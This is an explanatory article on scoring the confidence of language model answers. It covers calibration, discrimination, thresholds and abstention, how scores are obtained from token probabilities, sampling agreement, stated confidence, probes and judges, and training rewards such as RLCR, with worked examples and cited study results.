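# Scoring single answers and whole models: confidence thresholds for accepting or rejecting what a language model says

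## What is the difference between scoring one answer and scoring a whole model?

A large language model is a computer program that answers a written question by producing text, one word or part of a word at a time. Some of its answers are wrong, and these usually read as fluently as the right ones. People who build or use such models therefore want to measure how far to trust them. They can use a *local score*, which estimates how likely one answer is to be correct, or a *global score*, which applies to a whole task or a whole model. The most familiar global score is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.

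A *confidence threshold* connects the two. It is the lowest local score at which the software around a model shows an answer to the user. If an answer scores lower, the software withholds it. This is called *abstention*, a term that also covers a model replying that it does not know. The software applies the threshold to one answer at a time, but finding out whether the threshold is a good one requires counting errors across many answers.

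The local score, which rates a single answer, matters at the moment of answering. If a nurse asks a hospital's question-answering system about a drug dose, the system's average on last year's test questions is of little help. The nurse, or the software between the nurse and the model, needs a score for the answer about this dose. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists what software can do with such a score: let the response through, reject it, look up evidence for its doubtful parts or hand the case to a person. The hospital's buyer, however, must choose a model months before the nurse asks anything, when there is no answer to score, and so has to go by how often each model was right on questions with known answers. Regulators and developers deciding on a release are in much the same position.

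*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) writes a local score as a function s(x, a) with values between 0 and 1, where x is the question and a is one particular answer to it. A local score differs from *uncertainty*, which describes how widely a model's possible answers to a question spread out, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) also point out in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*. Uncertainty is not the probability that a particular answer is correct.

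### One hundred answers

The following example is invented. A model has answered 100 questions, and each answer carries one of four confidence scores.

| Confidence (local score) | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |
| 0.80 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 0.40 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| All answers | 100 | 76 | 24 | 76% |

The model's accuracy is 76%. Its mean confidence is also 76%, since (40 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.40) / 100 = 0.76.

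A user cannot tell from either figure which 24 answers are wrong. Without the local scores in the first column, a user who knew only the accuracy would have to give each of the 100 answers the same 24% chance of being wrong. With the local scores, the chance of error is 5% for an answer in the top row and 60% for one in the bottom row, and 17 of the 24 errors are among the 35 answers with scores of 0.60 or less. The local scores still do not identify individual errors, because two wrong answers have the same 0.95 score as 38 right ones, and six right answers have a score of only 0.40.

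### Calibration and discrimination

Local scores can be judged on two separate properties. One is *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Of the answers with a confidence of 80%, about 80% should be right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, write perfect calibration as P(correct | score = p) = p, for every value of p. The table meets this condition in every row. Calibration gives a score its practical meaning, because users can expect answers with a calibrated score of 0.85 to be wrong about 15% of the time.

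A single answer cannot show whether a score is calibrated. If the scores are calibrated, about two in 40 answers scored 0.95 will be wrong, and any one wrong answer may be one of those two. Calibration is therefore a global score, although it is calculated from single answers. This affects the choice of statistical test. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence under two prompt formats. Every answer has a raw confidence value, so the study could compare those values with an ordinary paired test. A common measure of miscalibration, *expected calibration error*, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. This produces only one value for a whole dataset, so the study had to resample the dataset 1,000 times to test a difference in it.

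A cruder check subtracts the share of correct answers from the mean confidence. A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. The result for the table is zero, but that is weaker evidence of good calibration than a match in every row, because overconfidence in one row can cancel underconfidence in another. Real models are seldom as well calibrated as the invented one in the table. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The excess was larger on hard tasks, and the models were underconfident on the easiest ones.

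*Discrimination* is how well the local score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table contains 76 × 24 = 1,824 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 1,284 pairs, and half of the 326 ties adds 163, so the AUROC is (1,284 + 163) / 1,824, or about 0.79.

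The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and calibration depends on their values, so one can be good while the other is bad. Two altered versions of the example, with the same 100 answers, show this. In one, every answer has a score of 0.76. In the other, every original score is cut in half, so the answers in the top row score 0.475 although 95% of them are right. The last column below gives the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which is sensitive to both poor ordering and poor calibration.

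| Version of the local scores | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.143 |
| 0.76 for every answer | 76% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.182 |
| Every score halved | 76% | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.297 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless with a threshold, because any threshold would accept either all 100 answers or none. The halved scores would still work, as long as whoever sets the threshold knows the scores were halved and lowers the threshold to match.

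People sometimes show a pattern similar to the halved scores. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* (2026) reports on a test in which anaesthesiology residents answered 13 items and marked the answers they felt confident about. They were right on 80.9% of the items but confident on only 64.2%. Their confidence was still informative, since 90.8% of the confident answers were correct, compared with 63.3% of the rest. It is uncertain how underconfident they were, because the residents marked answers rather than giving probabilities, and may have left an answer unmarked while still thinking it more likely right than wrong. The difference between the two accuracy figures does not depend on that. About half of the residents were confident in at least one wrong answer.

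Psychologists usually call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", where metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) apply the term to language models in *Metacognition in LLMs*. Katyal and Fleming (2024) note in *The future of metacognition research* that a general habit of giving high or low ratings does not affect the AUROC, but performance on the task does. When two models differ in accuracy, that may therefore explain part of any difference in their AUROCs.

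Two more global scores depend on the threshold. *Coverage* is the share of all questions for which the user sees an answer. In the example, coverage is 65% if the software shows only answers with a score of 0.80 or more. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the answers shown, which here is 7 out of 65, or about 11%.

### Local and global confidence in people

The words "local" and "global" come from research on how people judge their own performance, but the distinction is older than this usage. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, predicted that people's confidence in a given answer would differ systematically from their estimate of how many answers they get right in the long run. They named this the confidence-frequency effect and confirmed it in two experiments.

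*Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (Rouault, Dayan and Fleming, 2019) reports three experiments on how people get from judging single answers to judging their overall performance. In the first, 29 online participants judged which of two boxes, shown for 300 milliseconds, held more dots. Each block of 24 judgments switched at random between two tasks, which participants could tell apart by colour. Each task was either easy or difficult, depending on the difference in the number of dots, and came either with or without feedback after each judgment on whether it was correct. At the end of the block, participants chose the task they thought they were better at, with a cash bonus depending on the choice, and rated their overall performance on both. The choice and the ratings served as the global estimates.

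Participants were right 85% of the time on easy tasks and 67% on difficult ones, with or without feedback. But feedback had a large effect on how well they believed they had done. They chose tasks without feedback less often and rated their performance on them lower. When choosing between an easy task without feedback and a difficult task with feedback, they picked the difficult one more often, by 28 percentage points, although they had done worse on it. No money depended on the ratings, so the fact that they fell too suggests that people weren't simply preferring to bet on tasks they had information about.

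The second experiment, with 29 new participants, varied the length of the blocks. More trials helped people tell the easy task from the difficult one when both gave feedback, but not when neither did. In the third, 46 participants rated their confidence after every judgment that received no feedback. These local ratings averaged 0.80 for correct judgments and 0.72 for errors. The difference in average confidence between two tasks predicted which one a participant would choose at the end, and accuracy and reaction time did not improve the prediction once confidence was included. Rouault and colleagues conclude that people build their global estimates partly from local confidence. The evidence for this is correlational, because the experimenters measured local confidence but did not manipulate it.

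Cavalan, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2023), in *From local to global estimations of confidence in perceptual decisions*, found that people's confidence in a series of decisions is not simply the average of their confidence in each one. Across three experiments, people were more overconfident when they judged single decisions than when they judged a series as a whole, and calculation errors did not explain the difference.

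Later work suggests that whether people are overconfident depends on the task, but that confidence in single answers tends to be higher than confidence in a set of answers when a study measures both on the same scale. Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, had 26 people look for a target among six striped patches and rate their confidence either for each trial or for five trials together. Participants underestimated themselves in both cases, but by about five percentage points less when rating single trials. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition and self-esteem*, also found underestimation at both levels in a dot-counting task, whereas the earlier studies of general knowledge that they review mostly show overestimation of single answers and underestimation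 of the total.

Otomo and Kawachi also compared ratings made before and after the decision. Local ratings made afterwards matched a person's successes and failures most closely. Ratings made before the patches appeared showed no reliable relation to them, but the study had so few participants that it could have missed a weak one.

### Answer, question, task and model

Papers on language models more often use the terms "response-level" and "model-level", and some use "local" for part of one output and "global" for the whole output. The task is a level between the response and the model. The table above is at the task level, since it covers 100 questions of one kind put to one model. The same model would have a different table for contract law than for school arithmetic, and a single figure for the model is an average over whichever tasks the evaluator chose to include. Katyal and Fleming describe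 similar levels in people, giving the example of a student who struggles with one question in a physics exam and begins to doubt their aptitude for physics.

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Yang and colleagues therefore separate response-level confidence, the chance that a particular answer is right, from query-level confidence, the chance that the model would get the question right if asked again. If a model answers a question correctly in 70% of attempts, the ideal query-level score is 0.7, while the ideal response-level score is 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. A score of 0.7 describes the model's ability on that question perfectly, but its expected Brier score against single responses is still 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This is the variance in correctness, and Yang and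 colleagues prove that the gap between the response-level and query-level Brier scores always equals it.

They also measured how much the difference matters by predicting, for 500 mathematics problems, the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed. One predictor was perfect knowledge of whether a single sampled answer was right. For Qwen3-8B, its mean squared error rose from 0.054 with one attempt to 0.154 with 64. Over the same range, the error fell from 0.047 to 0.013 for a simple classifier trained to estimate the query-level chance of success from the model's internal activations. Knowing that one answer is wrong is enough to justify withholding it, but is a poor guide to whether the model is worth asking again.

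## Where does the confidence score for a single answer come from?

Developers who build software around a language model have to choose how to assign confidence scores to its answers. The choice depends largely on how much of the model's computation they can see. A developer who runs an open model can inspect every number it computes, while one who uses a company's model over the internet may receive only the text of the answer.

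| Source of the score | What the software needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the words | None |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text only | One full generation for each repeat |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few words |
| Probability that the answer is true | The probabilities behind the words | One short query |
| Classifier on internal activations | The model's activations, and graded answers for training | Almost none |
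| Second model as judge | Text only, and another model | One query to the judge |

### Token probabilities

Models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and software can combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer into one score. For an answer of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, the usual formulas are:

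- joint probability: p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L (the sum of the logarithms gives the same ranking);
- length-normalised probability: (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L), which is the geometric mean;
- minimum probability: the smallest of the L values.

An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a joint probability of 0.36, a length-normalised probability of 0.71 and a minimum of 0.5. If the model pads the answer with two more tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the joint probability falls to 0.29 and the length-normalised probability rises to 0.78, although the content is the same. The minimum stays at 0.5, but it depends entirely on one token, which may be unimportant. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) found that the minimum worked well on a set of factual questions and poorly on school arithmetic.

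*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the average log-probability per token, which ranks answers in the same order as the length-normalised probability. Its AUROC on trivia questions was between 0.76 and 0.85 for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These values depend on how well the researcher marks the answers. An earlier version of the study used an automatic marker that rejected 53% of one model's correct answers because it failed to recognise a correct name inside a longer sentence. Better marking lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.79.

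Token probabilities measure how likely one particular wording is, but the same right answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.45, "The capital is Canberra" 0.35 and "Sydney" 0.20. The right answer has a total probability of 0.80, but its most likely wording has only 0.45.

Models that reason in writing before they answer have the opposite problem. They have usually settled on an answer during the reasoning, so the answer's tokens have high probabilities whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports an expected calibration error of 0.36 for this score on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The score's AUROC there was 0.72, the highest of the methods compared, so it ranked answers fairly well even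 though its values were far too high. On mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Most models choose words partly at random, so software can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The simplest measure, the *exact match rate*, is the share of repeats that are identical to the original answer. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia ten times, giving "Canberra" four times, "Canberra, ACT" three times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. If the original answer was "Canberra", three of the nine repeats match it exactly, so the score is 0.33. Counting every repeat with the same meaning would give six of nine, or 0.67.

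*Semantic entropy* deals with differences in wording by grouping answers by meaning. A separate language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so, the software puts them in the same group. If P(C) is the share of answers in group C, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C).

The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n answers differ in meaning. In the example, the groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.80 with natural logarithms. Bouchard and Chauhan compute a confidence score as 1 − entropy / log n, which is 0.65 here. Treating the two ways of writing "Canberra" as different answers would lower the score to 0.44.

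Semantic entropy is a property of the whole set of answers, so "Canberra" and "Melbourne" would both get a score of 0.65. This is a drawback when using a threshold to accept or reject one particular answer. Generating repeated answers also takes a lot of compute, especially for a reasoning model, because each repeat is a new chain of reasoning that can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

Confidence scores based on agreement fail most seriously when the model makes the same error every time. If it answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten when asked for the capital of Australia, the exact match rate is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, so the wrong answer gets the highest possible confidence. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because agreement measures how consistently the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

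### Confidence stated in words or numbers

Software can also ask the model for a confidence score. If the model replies "Canberra, 90%", the local score is 0.90. Developers who ask for words such as "low" or "high" have to assign a number to each word. Asking works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024), an early study of 11 models, found that the reliability of the scores depended strongly on how the request was worded.

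Models also use very little of the confidence scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and to give their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent values covered between 78.2% and 92.1% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. Because those answers all have the same score, no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. The invented table of 100 answers, which has only four confidence scores, is fairly realistic in this respect.

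Dai and Wang also varied the scale. When they allowed only values from 60 to 100, the models' scores still clustered near the top. Every model did better with a scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100, on a measure that compares a model's performance on the task with how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this advantage is weaker than the evidence for clustering, because the measure comes from tasks with two alternatives, and Cacioli argues that it is not well defined for open-ended questions, which made up part of the test.

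Is stated confidence better or worse than the alternatives? Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, review earlier studies and report that token probabilities usually discriminated better. For reasoning models, stated confidence compares well with agreement. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested both on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. They also tried a combined score:

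combined score = ½ × agreement + ½ × average stated confidence.

Agreement here is the share of samples that give the most common answer, and the average stated confidence covers only those samples. If a model answers "Canberra" in both of two samples, with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, agreement is 1 and average confidence is 0.85, so the combined score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.85, or about 0.93. The AUROC values below are averages over models and tasks.

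| Score | Answers sampled | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Using both signals with two samples distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than using either signal alone with eight, and took about a quarter of the compute. Combining them probably helps because the two signals tend to fail on different answers.

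### The probability that the answer is true

A further method, which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, has two steps. The model first answers the question. The software then shows it the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of those two replies instead of the reply itself:

P(True) = p("true") / [p("true") + p("false")].

If "true" has a probability of 0.63 and "false" 0.27, the score is 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, so it avoids the clustering on round numbers. It also avoids the problem of several phrasings, because only two replies count. But the same model produces the answer and checks it. If it learned in training that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably give "true" a high probability when it checks that answer.

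### A classifier trained on internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations* or a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether an answer is right. Researchers train it on answers that they have already marked. The usual form is

score = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

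In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on 10,000 trivia questions. It reads the hidden state at the point where a reasoning model has finished its reasoning and is about to answer. When asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture, the model, Qwen3-14B, answered York and stated a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The weighted sum for this answer was about 0.69, which gives a probe score of 0.665, still too high but lower than the stated value.

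Across two models and four sets of factual questions, the probe's expected calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. For Qwen3-14B, it was 0.015 compared with 0.178 on the kind of questions used in training, and 0.014 compared with 0.529 on another set, EntityQuestions. The probe was much worse at comparing different answers to the same question, with an AUROC of about 0.65. It mainly separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't. When Xi and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of several answers, it did about as well as choosing the most common answer.

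Probes can fail on unfamiliar material. The trivia probe still ranked answers to mathematics problems usefully, but its values no longer matched the share of right answers. Damani and colleagues had poorer results with a probe on a different model. The probe's calibration error was 0.10 on HotpotQA, its training dataset, and averaged 0.38 across six others. It used the model's final layer, whereas Xi and colleagues got the best results from layers about 60–65% of the way through and found that layers nearer the output did worse on unfamiliar questions. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, although the models and datasets also differed.

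A probe can also catch some of the consistent errors that agreement misses. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy with a probe that reads the model's activations for the question. On trivia questions, the better method depended on the model:

| Model | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of the probe |
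|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

For Qwen3 4B, a large share of the questions had semantic entropy near zero, and the answers included many errors. The probe gave these questions a wide range of scores, and often rated the errors as riskier. Phillips and colleagues therefore fed both scores into a second small classifier, which learned how to weight them. On trivia, biomedical and medical questions, the combination generally separated correct from incorrect answers better than entropy alone. It also usually kept the error rate among the answers shown closer to a chosen target.

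In practice, adding the probe helped most clearly for Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions. With entropy-based scores alone, no threshold brought the error rate down to 15% unless the system withheld nearly every answer. Adding the probe lowered the minimum error rate the system could reach. The main exception was semantic entropy on the medical questions, the hardest set, where adding the probe did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. All four models were small and all the answers were short, so it is unknown how much the probe would help leading models. The second classifier was also trained on the same data as the probe, which probably makes the results look slightly too good.

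### A second model as judge

Software can send the question and answer to a second model, called a judge, instead of asking the first model to check its own answer. Bouchard and Chauhan asked judges to reply "Correct", "I am not sure" or "Incorrect", and converted the replies to scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The judges did badly. On one set of arithmetic word problems, the better of two judges had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a score based on semantic entropy. The models were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are several generations old, and a current model would probably judge arithmetic far better. Even with newer models, though, a scale with three values leaves very little choice of threshold, and a judge that has learned the same false fact as the answering model will approve the error.

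Developers can also train a separate model to score answers. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to read a question and a worked solution and estimate the chance that the solution was right. The fine-tuned model's calibration error was only 0.07 on HotpotQA but 0.24 on other datasets. The method also requires running two large models.

A developer with enough marked answers can combine scores from several sources. Bouchard and Chauhan used marked answers to tune a weighted average of scores, which ranked first or second in AUROC on four of six datasets.

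### Training a model to state its confidence accurately

Many reasoning models learn through *reinforcement learning*, in which a training program gives each output a reward and adjusts the model to produce more outputs like those with high rewards. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an error gets 0 however confident the model was, so this reward doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

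Damani and colleagues changed the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model states a confidence c between 0 and 1 along with its answer. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = z − (c − z)².

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. With a confidence of 1, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1. With a confidence of 0, either answer scores 0.

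Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is zero when c = p and reduces the reward for any other value, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the running example, 12 of the 20 answers with a confidence of 0.60 are right, so their average reward is 0.36. If the model had stated 0.95 for all 20, the average would have been 0.24.

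The reward needs a correctness term as well as a calibration term, because with calibration alone a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of 0. Some calibration terms still encourage this even when correctness is rewarded. The logarithmic penalty, another common choice, subtracts −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. An answer with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected reward of about −0.31, even if the model states a confidence of exactly 0.30. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0, so the model would get a higher reward by answering hard questions wrong on purpose. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

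The RLCR reward is also related to thresholds. Suppose a system with threshold t scores z − t for an answer it shows, where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and scores nothing for an answer it withholds. It shows an answer with confidence c at every threshold up to c. Adding up its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives cz − c²/2, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that the RLCR reward is twice this total. RLCR therefore trains a model for all thresholds equally, including ones a particular developer would never use. Other methods train directly on AURC, the area under the curve that plots the error rate among shown answers against the share of questions answered.

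Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with the standard reward on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. In the results below, "Other datasets" are averages over question sets left out of training.

| Training data | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Standard | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
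| Mathematics | Standard | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but calibration improved greatly on familiar questions and less on unfamiliar ones, where an error of 0.21 is still too large for anyone to take the stated confidence at face value. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the analysis of its uncertainty that the RLCR model writes before stating its confidence. When the researchers left this analysis out, the calibration error on HotpotQA was still only 0.09, and adding it to the model with the standard reward lowered that model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

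The derivation shows which stated confidence maximizes the reward, but the model may not learn to state it in training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trace the problem to the clustering of stated confidence. Before training, fewer than 5% of the responses from three models had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, so a model that almost never states 0.4 has little chance to learn when 0.4 would be right. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

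Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning, using examples of its own answers with confidence values spread evenly over the scale. Each value is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of that answer, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, a right answer gets 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. With this extra stage, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects.

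Xi and colleagues replace the confidence stated in a model's sample answers with the probe's score, then fine-tune a model on the edited answers, without using reinforcement learning. This lowered the calibration error of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on unfamiliar questions from 0.542 to 0.113. Users of the fine-tuned model don't need access to its activations.

### Confidence before and after answering

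A model can state its confidence before it starts work on a question or after it has an answer, and the two values estimate different things. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as

confidence before = P(correct | question)

confidence after = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer).

A confidence score can apply to the question (query-level confidence) or to one particular answer (response-level confidence). Software can also track confidence at points within the reasoning.

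Finlay and colleagues trained models to state one confidence value before reasoning and another after answering. The first was trained to match the success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second to match whether the individual answer was correct. On mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single confidence value. Accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best method. Matching each value to its own target helped most on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

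If a model's confidence is low before it answers, the software can look up documents or send the question to a larger model without first generating an answer. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) obtain such a confidence score without training or generating any text. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately, and take the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The score takes little compute but can be weak. For Phi-3-mini, a small model, the AUROC was 0.65 on trivia and 0.53 on school arithmetic, and averaging the probability over several layers and tokens did not improve the result on trivia.

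Confidence measured after answering is in principle the better choice for deciding whether to show an existing answer. A score computed before the model answers is the same for "Canberra" and "Sydney", so a threshold would have to show both or withhold both. But a score computed afterward may still not distinguish them. The probe that Xi and colleagues trained had access to the model's complete reasoning, yet it separated questions much better than it separated answers to the same question.

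## Can a model judge its overall success well and its single answers badly?

Suppose a second model also gets 76 of the 100 questions in the running example right, but gives every answer a confidence of 0.76, as described earlier. Its estimate of its total score is exact, yet no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If the software picked 65 of its answers at random, about 49 would be right. The original model gives 65 answers a confidence of 0.80 or more, and 58 of those are right.

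A standard way of splitting the Brier score shows what the second model lacks:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + squared calibration error.

Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. For both models it is 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.182. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy. It is 0.039 for the original model and 0 for the second, which has only one confidence level. Both calibration errors are 0, so the Brier scores are 0.143 and 0.182. An estimate of the total number of correct answers depends only on average confidence, so it can be exactly right even when resolution is 0.

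*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) makes the same comparison with real answers. A model answered 100 questions by voting among four attempts, and 62 of the answers were right. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.62 yields a Brier score of 0.236. A small classifier that combined seven signals, including the winning answer's share of the votes, scored 0.147, with an AUROC of 0.833. Of the 50 answers it ranked highest, 47 were right. Its ranking was of little use for the other 50, since 6 of the next 25 were right and 9 of the last 25. The classifier was fitted and tested on the same 100 questions, using cross-validation, so the result needs to be confirmed on new ones.

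High accuracy doesn't guarantee good confidence scores either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models had worse Brier scores than they would have got by guessing at random and stating calibrated confidence in those guesses.

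### Estimated totals and single answers in five tasks

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared how well people and chatbots judged their single answers and their overall success. Participants predicted the winners of American football games and of nine Oscar categories, guessed what 20 quick sketches showed, and answered two sets of questions with two options each. One set had 22 trivia questions, and the other had 30 questions about a university, based on data that were not online.

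Participants gave their confidence after each answer and estimated their total score at the end. In the last three tasks they also predicted the total beforehand, after a few practice items. They got no feedback during the main rounds. Each chatbot did the Oscars task 15 times, the sketches 30 times and the two question sets 100 times. The scores below are averages over those runs.

| Task | Model | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after | AUROC |
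|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscars (9) | ChatGPT-3.5 | 5.20 | – | 5.83 | 0.75 |
| Oscars (9) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6.13 | – | 6.13 | 0.58 |
| Sketches (20) | ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 0.76 |
| Sketches (20) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 0.74 |
| Trivia (22) | ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 0.57 |
| Trivia (22) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 0.62 |
| Trivia (22) | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 0.65 |
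| Trivia (22) | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 0.48 |
| University (30) | ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | 0.54 |
| University (30) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | 0.58 |
| University (30) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 0.52 |
| University (30) | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 0.54 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 came close to the invented model that gives every answer the same score. It predicted about 19 right answers on the university questions and got about 19, but its confidence in single answers was almost useless for identifying which ones were right. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's average estimate for the Oscars was exactly right, but its AUROC was not reliably above chance.

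Gemini 1.5 Flash had the opposite problem with the sketches. It predicted that it would recognise ten of the 20 sketches in each run, recognised about one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised more than 14. Its few right answers still tended to have higher confidence than its wrong ones (AUROC 0.74), but that figure is uncertain because it rests on only about 28 right answers out of 600, and 11 of the 30 runs had none.

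An average over many runs can also make a model's estimates look better than they are. On average, ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would get 67.1% of the football games right, and it got 66.4%. But in a typical week its estimate was off by 9.4 percentage points. Its estimates hardly changed from week to week (a standard deviation of 2.2 points) and happened to be close to its average result, while its weekly results varied widely (12.5 points).

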